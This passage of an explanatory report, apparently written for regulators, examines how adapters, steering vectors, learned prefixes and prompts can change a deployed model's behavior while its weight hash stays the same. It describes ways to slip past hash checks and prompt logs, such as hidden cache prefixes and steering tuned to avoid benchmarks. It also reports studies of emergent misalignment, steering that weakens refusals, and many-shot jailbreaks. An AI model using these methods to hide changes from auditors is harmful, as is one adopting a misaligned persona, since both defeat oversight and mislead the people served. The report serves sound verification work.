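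Zeng and Lee prove only that suitable adapters exist, not that training would find them or that an adapter trained on limited examples would behave as intended on new ones. In their experiments on small nonlinear networks, ordinary training came closer to the target at low ranks than the adapters constructed in the proof, so the thresholds are not the lowest possible. For a verifier, the theorem is mainly a reason not to treat the base weights as a limit on behavior, since with a large enough adapter the frozen model may have very little influence on the answers.

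### How much behavior a small adapter can change

An operator rarely needs to reproduce an arbitrary model. Morris and colleagues tested how few trained numbers could improve a model's mathematics. They fixed a set of random matrices and used reinforcement learning to train only the coefficients that combine them into an update. With 13 coefficients, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7.6 billion parameters, correctly answered about 91% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The coefficients take up 26 bytes, fewer than the 32 in a SHA-256 hash.

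The improvement on that test is hard to judge, because the paper gives the model's score before this training as 76% in the text and 88.2% in its table of results, so the gain was either about 15 points or less than 4. The average over six mathematics tests, which is more informative, rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, compared with 55.2% when all the parameters were trained. Supervised training on worked answers achieved much less with so few numbers. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen models may have been trained on similar problems originally. The 26 bytes probably bring out an ability that the model already had. This is also a concern for a regulator, because the base model may have unwanted abilities or tendencies that a small adapter can bring out.

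Evidence of this comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example becomes harmful on many unrelated topics. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after training models on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that one of these models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and their colleagues found later in 2025 that the effect still occurs with a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter is one column and one row of numbers beside one matrix, as in the two-by-two example.

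Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using risky financial advice as training data. They asked eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model grade the answers. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply, as in the earlier work. Training on forty examples of good advice then seemed to reverse the misalignment, and even to protect the model against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but more fragile than earlier papers suggested. A standard benchmark of harmful requests showed no strong signal, because the adapter mainly changed the answers to harmless questions. A regulator who tested only whether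 the live service refuses harmful requests could easily miss the change.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and found that smaller adapters caused more misalignment. Of the 800 answers they collected at each rank, the share that was both coherent and misaligned was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data left it near zero. Their explanation is that a very small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow coding habit in isolation, so training amplifies a harmful persona that already exists in the model and also writes insecure code.

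This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. With models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, the share of misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice instead of code, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. All of these results come from one family of models, and some from a single training run.

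Nadaf's results also suggest that the training data matters a lot. In a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, 27.7% of answers were broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice. Training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2%, and presenting the same code as teaching material produced slightly more, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues had found. Nadaf could also cause misalignment without an adapter, by steering the model's activations along a particular direction. Adapters trained on small amounts of data can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

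These studies count against exempting adapters below a certain size from disclosure, because an adapter's size is a poor guide to what it does. They don't show that most small adapters are dangerous.

### Adapters generated on demand

A regulator could test each adapter and keep a list of approved hashes. This works if adapters are few and change slowly, which was a reasonable assumption when someone had to train each one. Since at least 2024, however, researchers have built systems that produce an adapter in a single pass through a network.

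These systems use a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the parameters of another network. Text-to-LoRA, a 2025 system summarized in *LatentSkill* (2026), takes a task description and returns the matrices A and B for the layers of a frozen model. *Parametric Skills* (2026) does the same with written descriptions of software engineering skills. One network encodes the text as a vector, the hypernetwork maps this vector to the matrices, and the server loads them alongside the base model.

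Other systems generate an adapter from a document, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes two of them. Doc-to-LoRA trains its hypernetwork to reproduce the effect the document would have in the prompt. *SHINE* (2026) adds learned memory tokens to the document, runs the base model over both, and passes the internal activations at those tokens to the hypernetwork.

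If the benefits office's operator converted every new policy circular into an adapter, each circular would make the regulator's list out of date. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that even storing one adapter per document can become unsustainable when documents keep arriving. They combine the documents' intermediate representations and generate a single fixed-rank adapter from the result. That adapter's hash depends on every document used, so adding one circular would produce a hash that no one has approved.

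The regulator could instead approve the hypernetwork and require the operator to record the texts given to it. If generation is deterministic, the regulator could then recreate any adapter and compare hashes. But the regulator would still have to judge how each text affects the model's behavior, which is as hard as judging a prompt. *vSFT* (2026) points out that operators can store and edit such adapters as ordinary text and create the matrices only when they need them, so there may be no adapter file to inspect between uses. In the system it proposes, an agent updates its own adapter during use in response to a supervisor's comments, so the agent could replace an approved adapter after the first correction.

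## Steering vectors and learned prefixes

An adapter changes how a layer transforms its input. An operator can also leave the layer's matrices alone and change the numbers that pass between layers. In activation steering, the serving program adds a fixed vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the running vector at one position, v is the steering vector, and α is a coefficient that sets the strength and direction of the change. In a model whose running vectors have 4,096 entries, v takes 8 KB at 16-bit precision. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 32 times as large.

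In the two-by-two example, let αv = (0, 2) and add it to the layer's output. The disputed claim goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2), so the layer rejects it, as it did with the adapter. But the incomplete application, which the adapter left at (0, 1), becomes (0, 3), because αv does not depend on the input and shifts every output by the same amount. A disputed claim with three times the evidence goes from (3, 0) to (3, 2), and the layer still refers it. The adapter's effect grows with the input, so it would turn the same claim into (3, 6), and the layer would reject it.

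Steering amounts to adding a bias. If a layer computes Wx + b, adding αv to its output gives Wx + (b + αv), the same result as replacing b with b + αv in the weight file. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that Llama-style layers have no bias. The weight files of these models therefore have no place for the vector, and an operator who wanted to store it there would have to change the architecture.

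The equivalence also requires the program to add the vector at every position. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) adds it only from the start of the model's answer, which a constant bias cannot reproduce. In either case, if the operator keeps v outside the model, W and b don't change, so the hash still matches whether the verifier computes it from the file or from GPU memory.

### Deriving a vector from contrasting examples

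To find a useful v, researchers compare the model's activations on contrasting examples. In contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024 and Raj adopts, each example is a question with two opposite answers, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. The model processes the question with each answer in turn, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer. The steering vector is the average difference over N examples:

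v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Suppose that in one example the activations are (2, 3) for a "reject" answer and (1, 1) for a "refer" answer, a difference of (1, 2). In a second example they are (1, 2) and (2, 0), a difference of (−1, 2). The average of the two differences is (0, 2). The first entries cancel because they reflect something other than the decision, perhaps the topic of the question.

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same idea to character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of responses, and an automated process can extract it from a written description of the trait alone. A negative α suppresses the trait, for instance one that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a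 trait without steering the model. Researchers later extracted a vector for each of the ten poles of the Big Five personality traits and found that they could combine these vectors with ordinary arithmetic.

An operator can therefore obtain a steering vector without training anything, and can later change its strength by editing one number, α. A verifier who has a hash of v can't determine what the vector does without also knowing α and the layer and positions where it is applied.

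### How well steering works

Raj tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on seven behaviors, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each test question offered two answers, and Raj measured the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behavior. Raj chose the layer and strength using one set of questions, then measured the effect on another set without changing them. Steering moved the probability by 12.4 percentage points on average, almost exactly as much as on the first set. Random vectors of the same length and vectors computed from the same examples with shuffled labels had almost no effect, so the effect of steering comes from the vector's direction.

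The loss of other abilities was harder to control. Raj looked for the strongest steering that kept the model's accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within a set limit. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behavior and direction allowed no steering. Only 9 of the other 24 kept both the effect and the accuracy on new questions, though Raj notes that statistical uncertainty may explain some of these failures. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 kept both. Models steered with settings chosen under the three-point limit still lost about 10 points on average on GSM8K, the math test, which wasn't among the three benchmarks. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and 14 of the 56 individual results clearly showed a drop.

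A regulator who repeated standard benchmarks on the live service could miss a steering vector, because an operator can choose a strength that barely changes those scores.

Steering was less predictable when the models wrote their own answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed the behavior. The average sycophancy score rose with the coefficient, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination score from 1.86 to about 2.08, and positive steering for refusal slightly reduced refusal. Raj did not check the scores against human judgments.

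The effect of a steering vector also varies between inputs, which is not visible in average results. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on a significant share of inputs. According to the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), they saw this in both a Llama and a Qwen model. This was partly because models are biased toward certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced. Vectors worked best when the model already tended toward the target behavior. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tried several ways of writing the training prompts. All of them shifted the average in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of individual samples shifted in the opposite direction.

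Adding the same vector everywhere can push two inputs in opposite directions in a real model, because the vector enters partway through and the later layers are nonlinear. This can't happen in the two-by-two example, where the shift is added directly to the scores. It can happen in the small network from the discussion of weight hashes, which computes W₂σ(W₁x). For x = (2, 1), its scores are 5 for "refer" and 3 for "reject". Adding (2, 0) to x changes them to 7 and 9, so the network now rejects the claim. For x = (0, 2), the same addition changes the scores from 4 and 0 to 8 and 0, which increases the lead of "refer" from 4 to 8. An operator who steered the benefits system toward strictness could therefore make it more lenient with some claimants, and a regulator who tested only a few claims could easily misjudge the overall effect.

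Braun and colleagues found that steering vectors tend to be more reliable when the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ are similar to one another. If the two differences in the earlier example had been (5, 2) and (−5, 2), the steering vector would still be (0, 2), but the differences would point in much less similar directions. A verifier who received only v could not tell the two cases apart.

### Side effects, and a comparison with prompts

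Steering toward one behavior often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open models and found widespread side effects. These were often asymmetric, meaning that steering toward one behavior increased a second, while steering toward the second reduced the first. The side effects were regular enough for the paper's method to predict their direction, which could help a regulator decide what to test.

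Some of these side effects concern safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering for other traits can weaken a model's safety training. In one case, steering toward "self-awareness" was enough for 42% of harmful requests to succeed. The effect correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the direction in activation space associated with refusal, and removing the overlap consistently reduced the effect. An operator could therefore unintentionally weaken a safeguard without changing the weights that passed the safety test.

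Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods, including prompts and adapters, on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The aim was to get a model to express a given concept in its answers. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on three measures: how clearly they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the question and how fluent they were. These are some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model, relative to the same model without any intervention:

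| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Trained steering vector with variable strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Average-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The trained vector had the largest effect of the four but also reduced relevance the most. The simple average difference, which is close to the method Raj tested, did worse than a prompt on all three measures. Across a broader set of eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues found no steering method that had a larger effect than prompting without also doing more damage. They attribute such side effects partly to concepts being entangled inside models, citing among others a 2024 study in which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce social bias by steering.

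These models are small and the concepts are mostly harmless, so the ranking may not hold for large models or for safety-related behavior. Still, it suggests that an operator who only wants a different result will usually do better with a prompt than with steering. Steering does let the operator adjust the strength continuously. It also leaves no text in the prompt log, which matters more to a verifier.

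### Prefixes that match no text

A learned prefix leaves no text either, but it enters the model through attention. The operator freezes the weights, trains a few vectors, and places them before the input. In prompt tuning, these vectors serve as token embeddings, and every layer processes them like ordinary tokens. In prefix tuning, the operator directly trains the prefix's keys and values at every layer.

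Li and Liang (2021) introduced prefix tuning in *Prefix-Tuning*. They reasoned that if suitable context can steer a model, an optimizer could search for that context among all vectors, not just those that correspond to words. To make GPT-2 describe data tables in English, they trained a prefix with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model and got results comparable to full fine-tuning. On news summaries with BART, another language model, a prefix of the same relative size scored 35.05 on a standard measure of overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 37.25 for full fine-tuning.

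The prefix changes a head's output in a simple way. Attention divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of the weights, and each sum splits into a part from the prefix and a part from the ordinary tokens. Let Z_P be the total of exp(q·k / √d) over the prefix positions and Z_C the total over the ordinary ones. Then

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix average, with λ = Z_P / (Z_P + Z_C)

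where the prefix average is what the head would return if it could attend only to the prefix. Because both totals depend on the query q, so does λ. Li and colleagues, who credit this formula to He and colleagues (2021), describe the prefix as a parallel branch with a gate.

In the running example, suppose the head reads only the current token, returns it unchanged and gives it a score of 0. The query is the input itself. We add a one-position prefix with key (0, −4) and value (1, 4), and leave out the √d. For the disputed claim, q·k = 0, so the prefix and the token have equal scores and λ is ½. The output is ½(1, 0) + ½(1, 4) = (1, 2). For the incomplete application, the prefix's score is −4 and λ is about 0.018, so the output stays close to (0, 1).

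| Attachment | Disputed claim (1, 0) | Incomplete application (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unmerged adapter | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Steering vector | (1, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Prefix | (1, 2) | about (0.02, 1.05) |

The weight hash matches in every row. Like the adapter, the prefix can target one kind of input, because its key determines which queries attend to it.

An operator can load a prefix directly into the key-value cache, where the program normally stores the keys and values computed for earlier tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Raj tested, ten prefix positions take up 655,360 numbers, or about 1.3 MB. The result of prompt tuning can be stored the same way. In models that generate text from left to right, the keys and values that the trained vectors produce at each layer can replace the vectors themselves, as long as the vectors come first and the program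 handles positions consistently.

A log of prompts would not reveal any of this, because it records only text, and these cache entries don't correspond to any text. At the benefits office, the log could accurately show the full approved standing instruction and claimant's message while the model also attended to ten positions that the log doesn't contain. Token positions need not reveal the prefix either. In models with rotary position encoding, the most common kind, the operator can rotate the prefix keys so that they behave like positions before the first logged token. An auditor with access to the cache as well as the log could recompute the keys and values from the logged text with the approved weights and look for cache entries that don't match.

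### What a prefix can make a frozen model do

How much the fixed weights restrict what a prefix can achieve depends on the model. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class, given a suitable prompt of trained vectors. The functions map one sequence to another and must be Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast the output can change with the input.

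In the proof, Wang and colleagues round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. They number the functions and build a transformer that reads the number from the prompt and applies the corresponding function. If the input and the output are each a single number with ten possible levels, there are 10¹⁰ functions, and ten prompt entries with ten levels each can number them all. With two input numbers and two output numbers, there are 10²⁰⁰ functions, which require 200 entries. The transformer in the proof is a huge lookup table built for this purpose, and nobody would expect training to produce one.

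Wang and colleagues also proved that, for a given single-layer transformer under fairly mild conditions, they could construct simple sets of examples that no prompt of any length can make it reproduce exactly. The formula for λ suggests why. Two inputs that end in the same token produce the same query, so the prefix average, p, is the same for both. Suppose the head's old outputs for these inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the goal is to swap them. A prefix can only move each output along a straight line toward p. To move (1, 0) to (0, 1), p has to lie beyond (0, 1) on the line through the two points. To move (0, 1) to (1, 0), it has to lie beyond (1, 0), at the opposite end. No p satisfies both, however many positions the prefix has. A rank-1 adapter makes this swap easily, as the earlier example showed.

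Wang and colleagues give conditions under which no prompt can make a multi-layer network produce exactly the same output for two different inputs. But a regulator shouldn't rely on such limits, because they concern exact reproduction and the strongest apply to a single layer. In a deep model, a prefix in the lower layers changes the queries, keys and values that higher layers compute, so it can change which words the model attends to.

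*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) removes the need for a specially constructed transformer. It shows that, with probability 1, an untrained network with one attention layer and random weights can be prompted to approximate any given function in a class similar to the Lipschitz functions.

Hsu and Lai's method relies on an older statistical technique, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts the value at a new point by averaging the values at known points, with more weight on nearby ones. Attention also computes a weighted average, so each prompt vector can store one known point. They solve a system of linear equations to choose each vector so that its value is the known answer and its attention score falls with distance from the query as the estimator requires. They also raise the scores of all the prompt vectors together, so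 that the query's attention to itself becomes negligible. If the known points were past claims and the decisions on them, the network would decide each new claim by its similarity to past ones. All the knowledge would be in the prompt, and a hash of the weights would identify only random numbers.

The construction requires many prompt vectors. For Lipschitz functions, the error bound falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors and D is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors if D is 1, and a million times as many if D is 10. The vectors also have to become longer as their number grows. The network returns a single number instead of text, and ordinary words would not generally provide the vectors it needs.

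Like Zeng and Lee's theorem on adapters, these results are a reason not to treat frozen weights as a limit on behavior. But they prove only that a prompt exists, not that someone could find it for a real model. In *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, Abbasi and Hooshmand (2025) likewise conclude that another theorem on prefixes does not imply practical learnability. That theorem needs only one attention head, with depth proportional to the sequence length, but it was presented without experiments. Hsu and Lai say earlier universality results do not guarantee that training will produce the required weights. Their own result avoids this problem because random weights are enough, but we can learn little from it about the text a trained model would write.

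The evidence from training is more modest. Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the settings, so they had to generate it from a smaller matrix through an extra network, which they discarded after training. Hsu and Lai mention 2025 experiments by Wang and Lin in which trained prompts made randomly initialized transformers memorize finite datasets.

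### Prefixes that cannot become weights

An operator can merge an adapter into the weight file. The operator can also merge a steering vector if the layer has a bias and the program adds the vector at every position. Li and colleagues prove that, except in special cases, a prefix cannot be merged into the weights of a standard attention head.

The proof considers an input of one token. Without a prefix, the head can attend only to that token, so the token's attention weight is 1 for any query. The output is therefore a fixed matrix times the input, plus a constant if the head has biases. With a prefix, the output also depends on λ, which varies with the input, so no choice of weights in the head can reproduce it.

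The running example confirms this. Its head has no biases, so without a prefix its output for (1, 1) would equal the sum of its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the prefix, those two outputs add up to about (1.02, 3.05). But for (1, 1) the prefix's score is −4 again, λ is 0.018, and the output is about (1, 1.05), so no single matrix gives all three outputs.

The proof covers one head at a time, so changes elsewhere in the network might still reproduce the effect of a prefix. Li and colleagues list this as an open question. Their technical report has not been peer reviewed. It names Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a contributor, and AI models checked its results, but this proof is short enough to check by hand.

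The result matters for a possible rule that would require operators to merge every attachment into the weight file before hashing it. The hash would then cover any adapter, and the regulator could test the merged model as a whole. But operators have no known way to merge a prefix into the weights, so the rule would have to either ban prefixes or require a separate hash for them.

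## System prompts, demonstrations and retrieved text

Most of what operators place before a user's message is ordinary text, unlike learned prefixes, which don't correspond to any text. It may be standing instructions in a system prompt, a few worked examples, passages from a document store or notes from earlier conversations. The network converts this text into keys and values and attends to them as it would to a learned prefix, so the weights and their hash stay the same. But for any given text, we can calculate a weight change that would have had the same effect on the next token.

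### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for a layer that consists of attention followed by an MLP. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP when the model sees only the current token, and let a_C be the vector it passes on when the context comes first. W is the first matrix of the MLP. With the context, the MLP starts by computing Wa_C. Without the context it would compute Wa, but it arrives at the same result if we add this matrix to W:

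ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Here ‖a‖² is aᵀa, the sum of the squared entries of a, which must not be zero. The proof takes three lines:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_C − a)(aᵀa) / ‖a‖²

= Wa + W(a_C − a)

= Wa_C

The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers in both cases, so it produces the same output. ΔW is one column times one row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible low-rank adapter. We could add any matrix that maps a to zero to ΔW and the result would also work, but ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it doesn't change W's output for vectors at right angles to a.

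In the running example, W is the identity matrix and the attention head returns the current token unchanged. Now put one context token in front, with key (0, 0) and value (1, 4). Every query gives the two tokens equal scores, so the head averages their values. For the disputed claim, this moves the attention output from (1, 0) to ½(1, 0) + ½(1, 4) = (1, 2), and the layer rejects the claim. The difference a_C − a is (0, 2) and ‖a‖² is 1, so

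ΔW = [0 0; 2 0]

This is the product BA from the discussion of adapters. For this claim, the context token and the trained adapter have exactly the same effect.

The incomplete application, (0, 1), moves to ½(0, 1) + ½(1, 4) = (0.5, 2.5). The difference is now (0.5, 1.5), and the formula gives

ΔW = [0 0.5; 0 1.5]

which is a different matrix. The adapter BA would have left this application at (0, 1).

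An operator who wanted to store the effect of the context in the weights would need one matrix that works for every input. The sum of the two matrices, [0 0.5; 2 1.5], works for both inputs so far. But take a third input, (1, 1), for a claim that is both disputed and incomplete. With the sum added to W, the layer returns (1.5, 4.5), whereas the context gives (1, 2.5). No single matrix fits all three. (A matrix and a bias together would, but only because this context token gets the same share of attention from every query.)

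The equivalence therefore holds token by token. Dherin and colleagues call the updates "implicit" because the computer never carries them out. For a 500-token answer from a 32-layer model, there would be 16,000 updates, one for each layer and token. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and every position in the text, again with a different update for each position.

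In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. To reproduce this, Dherin and colleagues add a_C − a to the last bias of the MLP. They compare this vector to a steering vector, and the rank-1 matrix to the edits researchers use to change single facts in a model. For one token, a context therefore amounts to a rank-1 adapter and a steering vector in each layer. They tested the formulas on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the outputs with the context differed from those with the patched weights by about 10⁻⁶.

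### Current architectures

Many current models have no biases, so the vector has to go somewhere else. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked this out for Gemma, Google's family of open models. The MLP in a Gemma layer has two input matrices, and each gets its own rank-1 change. After the MLP comes a normalization step, which rescales the vector to a standard length and multiplies each entry by a trained scale factor. Goldwaser and colleagues change these factors by

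Δm = (v_C − v) / h, entry by entry

where v and v_C are the residual stream after attention, without and with the context, and h is the normalized MLP output before scaling.

Dividing by h is numerically unstable when entries of h are close to zero. If the context shifts an entry by 2 and the corresponding entry of h is 0.001, the scale factor has to change by 2,000, and any rounding error in h grows by the same factor. If the entry of h is zero, there is usually no solution.

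To test the method, Goldwaser and colleagues gave Gemma 3 1B a prompt asking for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt as usual. The patched copy received no context, and the researchers recomputed its weights before every token to encode the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. In 32-bit arithmetic, both versions produced the same token every time. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens. A more stable variant, which puts most of the correction into the last matrix of the MLP, raised agreement to 100%.

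The method also worked on a larger Gemma model with an image in the prompt, and on Falcon 7B, which has no normalization after the MLP. On Falcon, every token matched even in bfloat16. The text tests used only a handful of short prompts. Goldwaser and colleagues give a proof for Llama, Mistral and mixture-of-experts models but did not run experiments on them. They also prove that an exact match can be impossible in a layer that ends in normalization without trainable scale factors, though they say no real architecture is built this way.

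### From a prompt to a stored patch

An exact stored update doesn't exist in general, but an approximate one may be good enough for an operator. Dherin and colleagues compute what they call a "thought patch", the single matrix that comes closest, in the least-squares sense, to the exact updates for a set of sample queries. For the three inputs in the running example, the best matrix to add to W is about

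[−0.17 0.33; 1.33 0.83]

| Input | Output with the context | Output with the stored patch |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed claim (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (0.83, 1.33) |
| Incomplete application (0, 1) | (0.5, 2.5) | (0.33, 1.83) |
| Both (1, 1) | (1, 2.5) | (1.17, 3.17) |

All the scores are wrong, but "reject" still scores highest in every row, as it does with the context. In the paper's own test, on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patch became more accurate on new queries as the number of sample queries rose to 100. Goldwaser and colleagues mention concurrent work by Mazzawi and colleagues that turns complex prompts into reusable patches for longer answers.

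The operator at the benefits office could use this method to turn a standing instruction into a small matrix and merge it into the weight file. As with a merged adapter, this would change the hash, even if the model made the same decisions as it did with the written instruction.

### What the equivalence does not show

Dherin and colleagues show that the implicit updates, taken one context token at a time, have the form of gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. This does not prove that a model trains itself on its prompt because, as they acknowledge, any sequence of additions to a matrix can take that form with a suitably chosen objective.

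There is some evidence of a closer connection between reading examples and training on them in special cases. With a simplified form of attention and hand-picked weights, reading a list of examples has exactly the same effect as one gradient step on the squared error. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight updates also pointed in much the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples. Neither result is about a language model reading a system prompt. Goldwaser and colleagues say that being able to express context as a weight change doesn't imply that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

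The text does not change the weights W, so its effect ends when the server drops the text.

The theorem also doesn't imply that an operator can find a text equivalent to any given weight change. It converts a context into a matrix, and converting a matrix back into a context may be impossible. The head in the running example returns an average of token values, so if no token in the vocabulary has a "reject" value above 4, no prompt of any length can raise that head's "reject" output for the disputed claim above 4. An adapter with B = (0, 10) raises it to 10. A deep model has many heads and layers, which makes its limits much harder to work out, but there is no reason to assume that it has none, and experiments are needed to find out how far text can change a trained model's behavior.

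### Demonstrations compared with fine-tuning

Much of the evidence comes from in-context learning, where the prompt contains solved examples and the model continues the pattern. According to *Structured Prompting* (2022), a typical context of 2,048 tokens held between 5 and 100 examples, and the paper proposed a way to reach 1,000. By 2024, much longer contexts had made it practical to use this many examples, an approach called "many-shot" prompting. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues cite several 2024 papers in which hundreds or thousands of examples improved results on difficult tasks. Also in 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that long runs of harmful dialogues in the prompt could overcome a model's refusals.

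Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't always help. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and the program ran out of memory with 1,024. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, even in larger models. But the same paper found that three examples in the prompt could match tuning on 5,000, so an operator may not need a long prompt to get a large effect.

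Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning a model on a dataset with putting the same data in its prompt. One dataset describes fictional celebrities in 3,600 single sentences. For some of the celebrities, the name always comes before the description, and the test asks for the name given the description. Gemini 1.5 Flash, fine-tuned on these sentences, scored close to zero, because it always preferred names that had come second in its training sentences. With the whole dataset in its prompt instead, the model got nearly everything right.

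The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller but still noticeable on reversed comparisons between made-up words, and minimal when the model had to draw conclusions about a category from a single fact. Fine-tuning matched the prompt, and in some cases did better, when the training set also included inferences that a model had drawn from the data in context.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests how well models learn the grammar of artificial languages, with at most 32 examples in the prompt. Here, by contrast, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models when they were tested on new strings from the language they had learned.

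Neither fine-tuning nor prompting is simply a stronger version of the other. If the benefits office issues a circular saying that form 12 replaces form 9, a model fine-tuned on that sentence might fail to answer which form replaced form 9, while the unmodified model with the circular in its prompt would probably get it right. A rule that treats fine-tuning as a change to the system and prompts as ordinary use would therefore miss some of the larger changes.

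### Broad misalignment from eight examples

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning a model. Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated what about the prompt causes this. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad advice, either on risky investments or on extreme sports, in two ways. In one version, each piece of advice was the assistant's answer to an earlier question. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents. They then asked 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects, and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the answers. They repeated this with ten different sets of eight for each kind of advice.

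When the advice appeared as documents, less than 1% of responses were misaligned. The share was 30 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports when the advice appeared as earlier answers. In response to a question about loneliness after a move abroad, the model given the earlier answers recommended cutting off the user's social support to force them to adapt, while the model given the documents suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

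Some of the questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 that did not. The gap hardly changed, at 28.6% against 1.1% for finance. People who rated a sample of answers without knowing which version had produced them found the same pattern.

The layout of the examples mattered less than whether the prompt presented them as behavior to continue. Adding an explicit request to continue in the same style raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 68% with the documents on finance. The same request with harmless documents of equal length produced no misaligned answers, so the effect needs both the bad advice and the request.

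The effect varies widely between models. Grok 4.1 followed the bad advice when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, with 35.2% misaligned responses for finance, but hardly ever when the same text appeared as the output of a software tool. Liu and colleagues found no difference between examples and documents in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. Adding more examples didn't make Gemini worse. Its gap for finance was largest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts as the model refused more often.

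The finding doesn't apply to all current models, but where it does, someone inspecting a configuration, such as a regulator, could have a complete copy of the eight texts and still not know whether to expect misaligned answers in under 1% of cases or in about 30%. The rate depends on the template, the part of the serving program that decides where each text goes in the prompt and how to label it.

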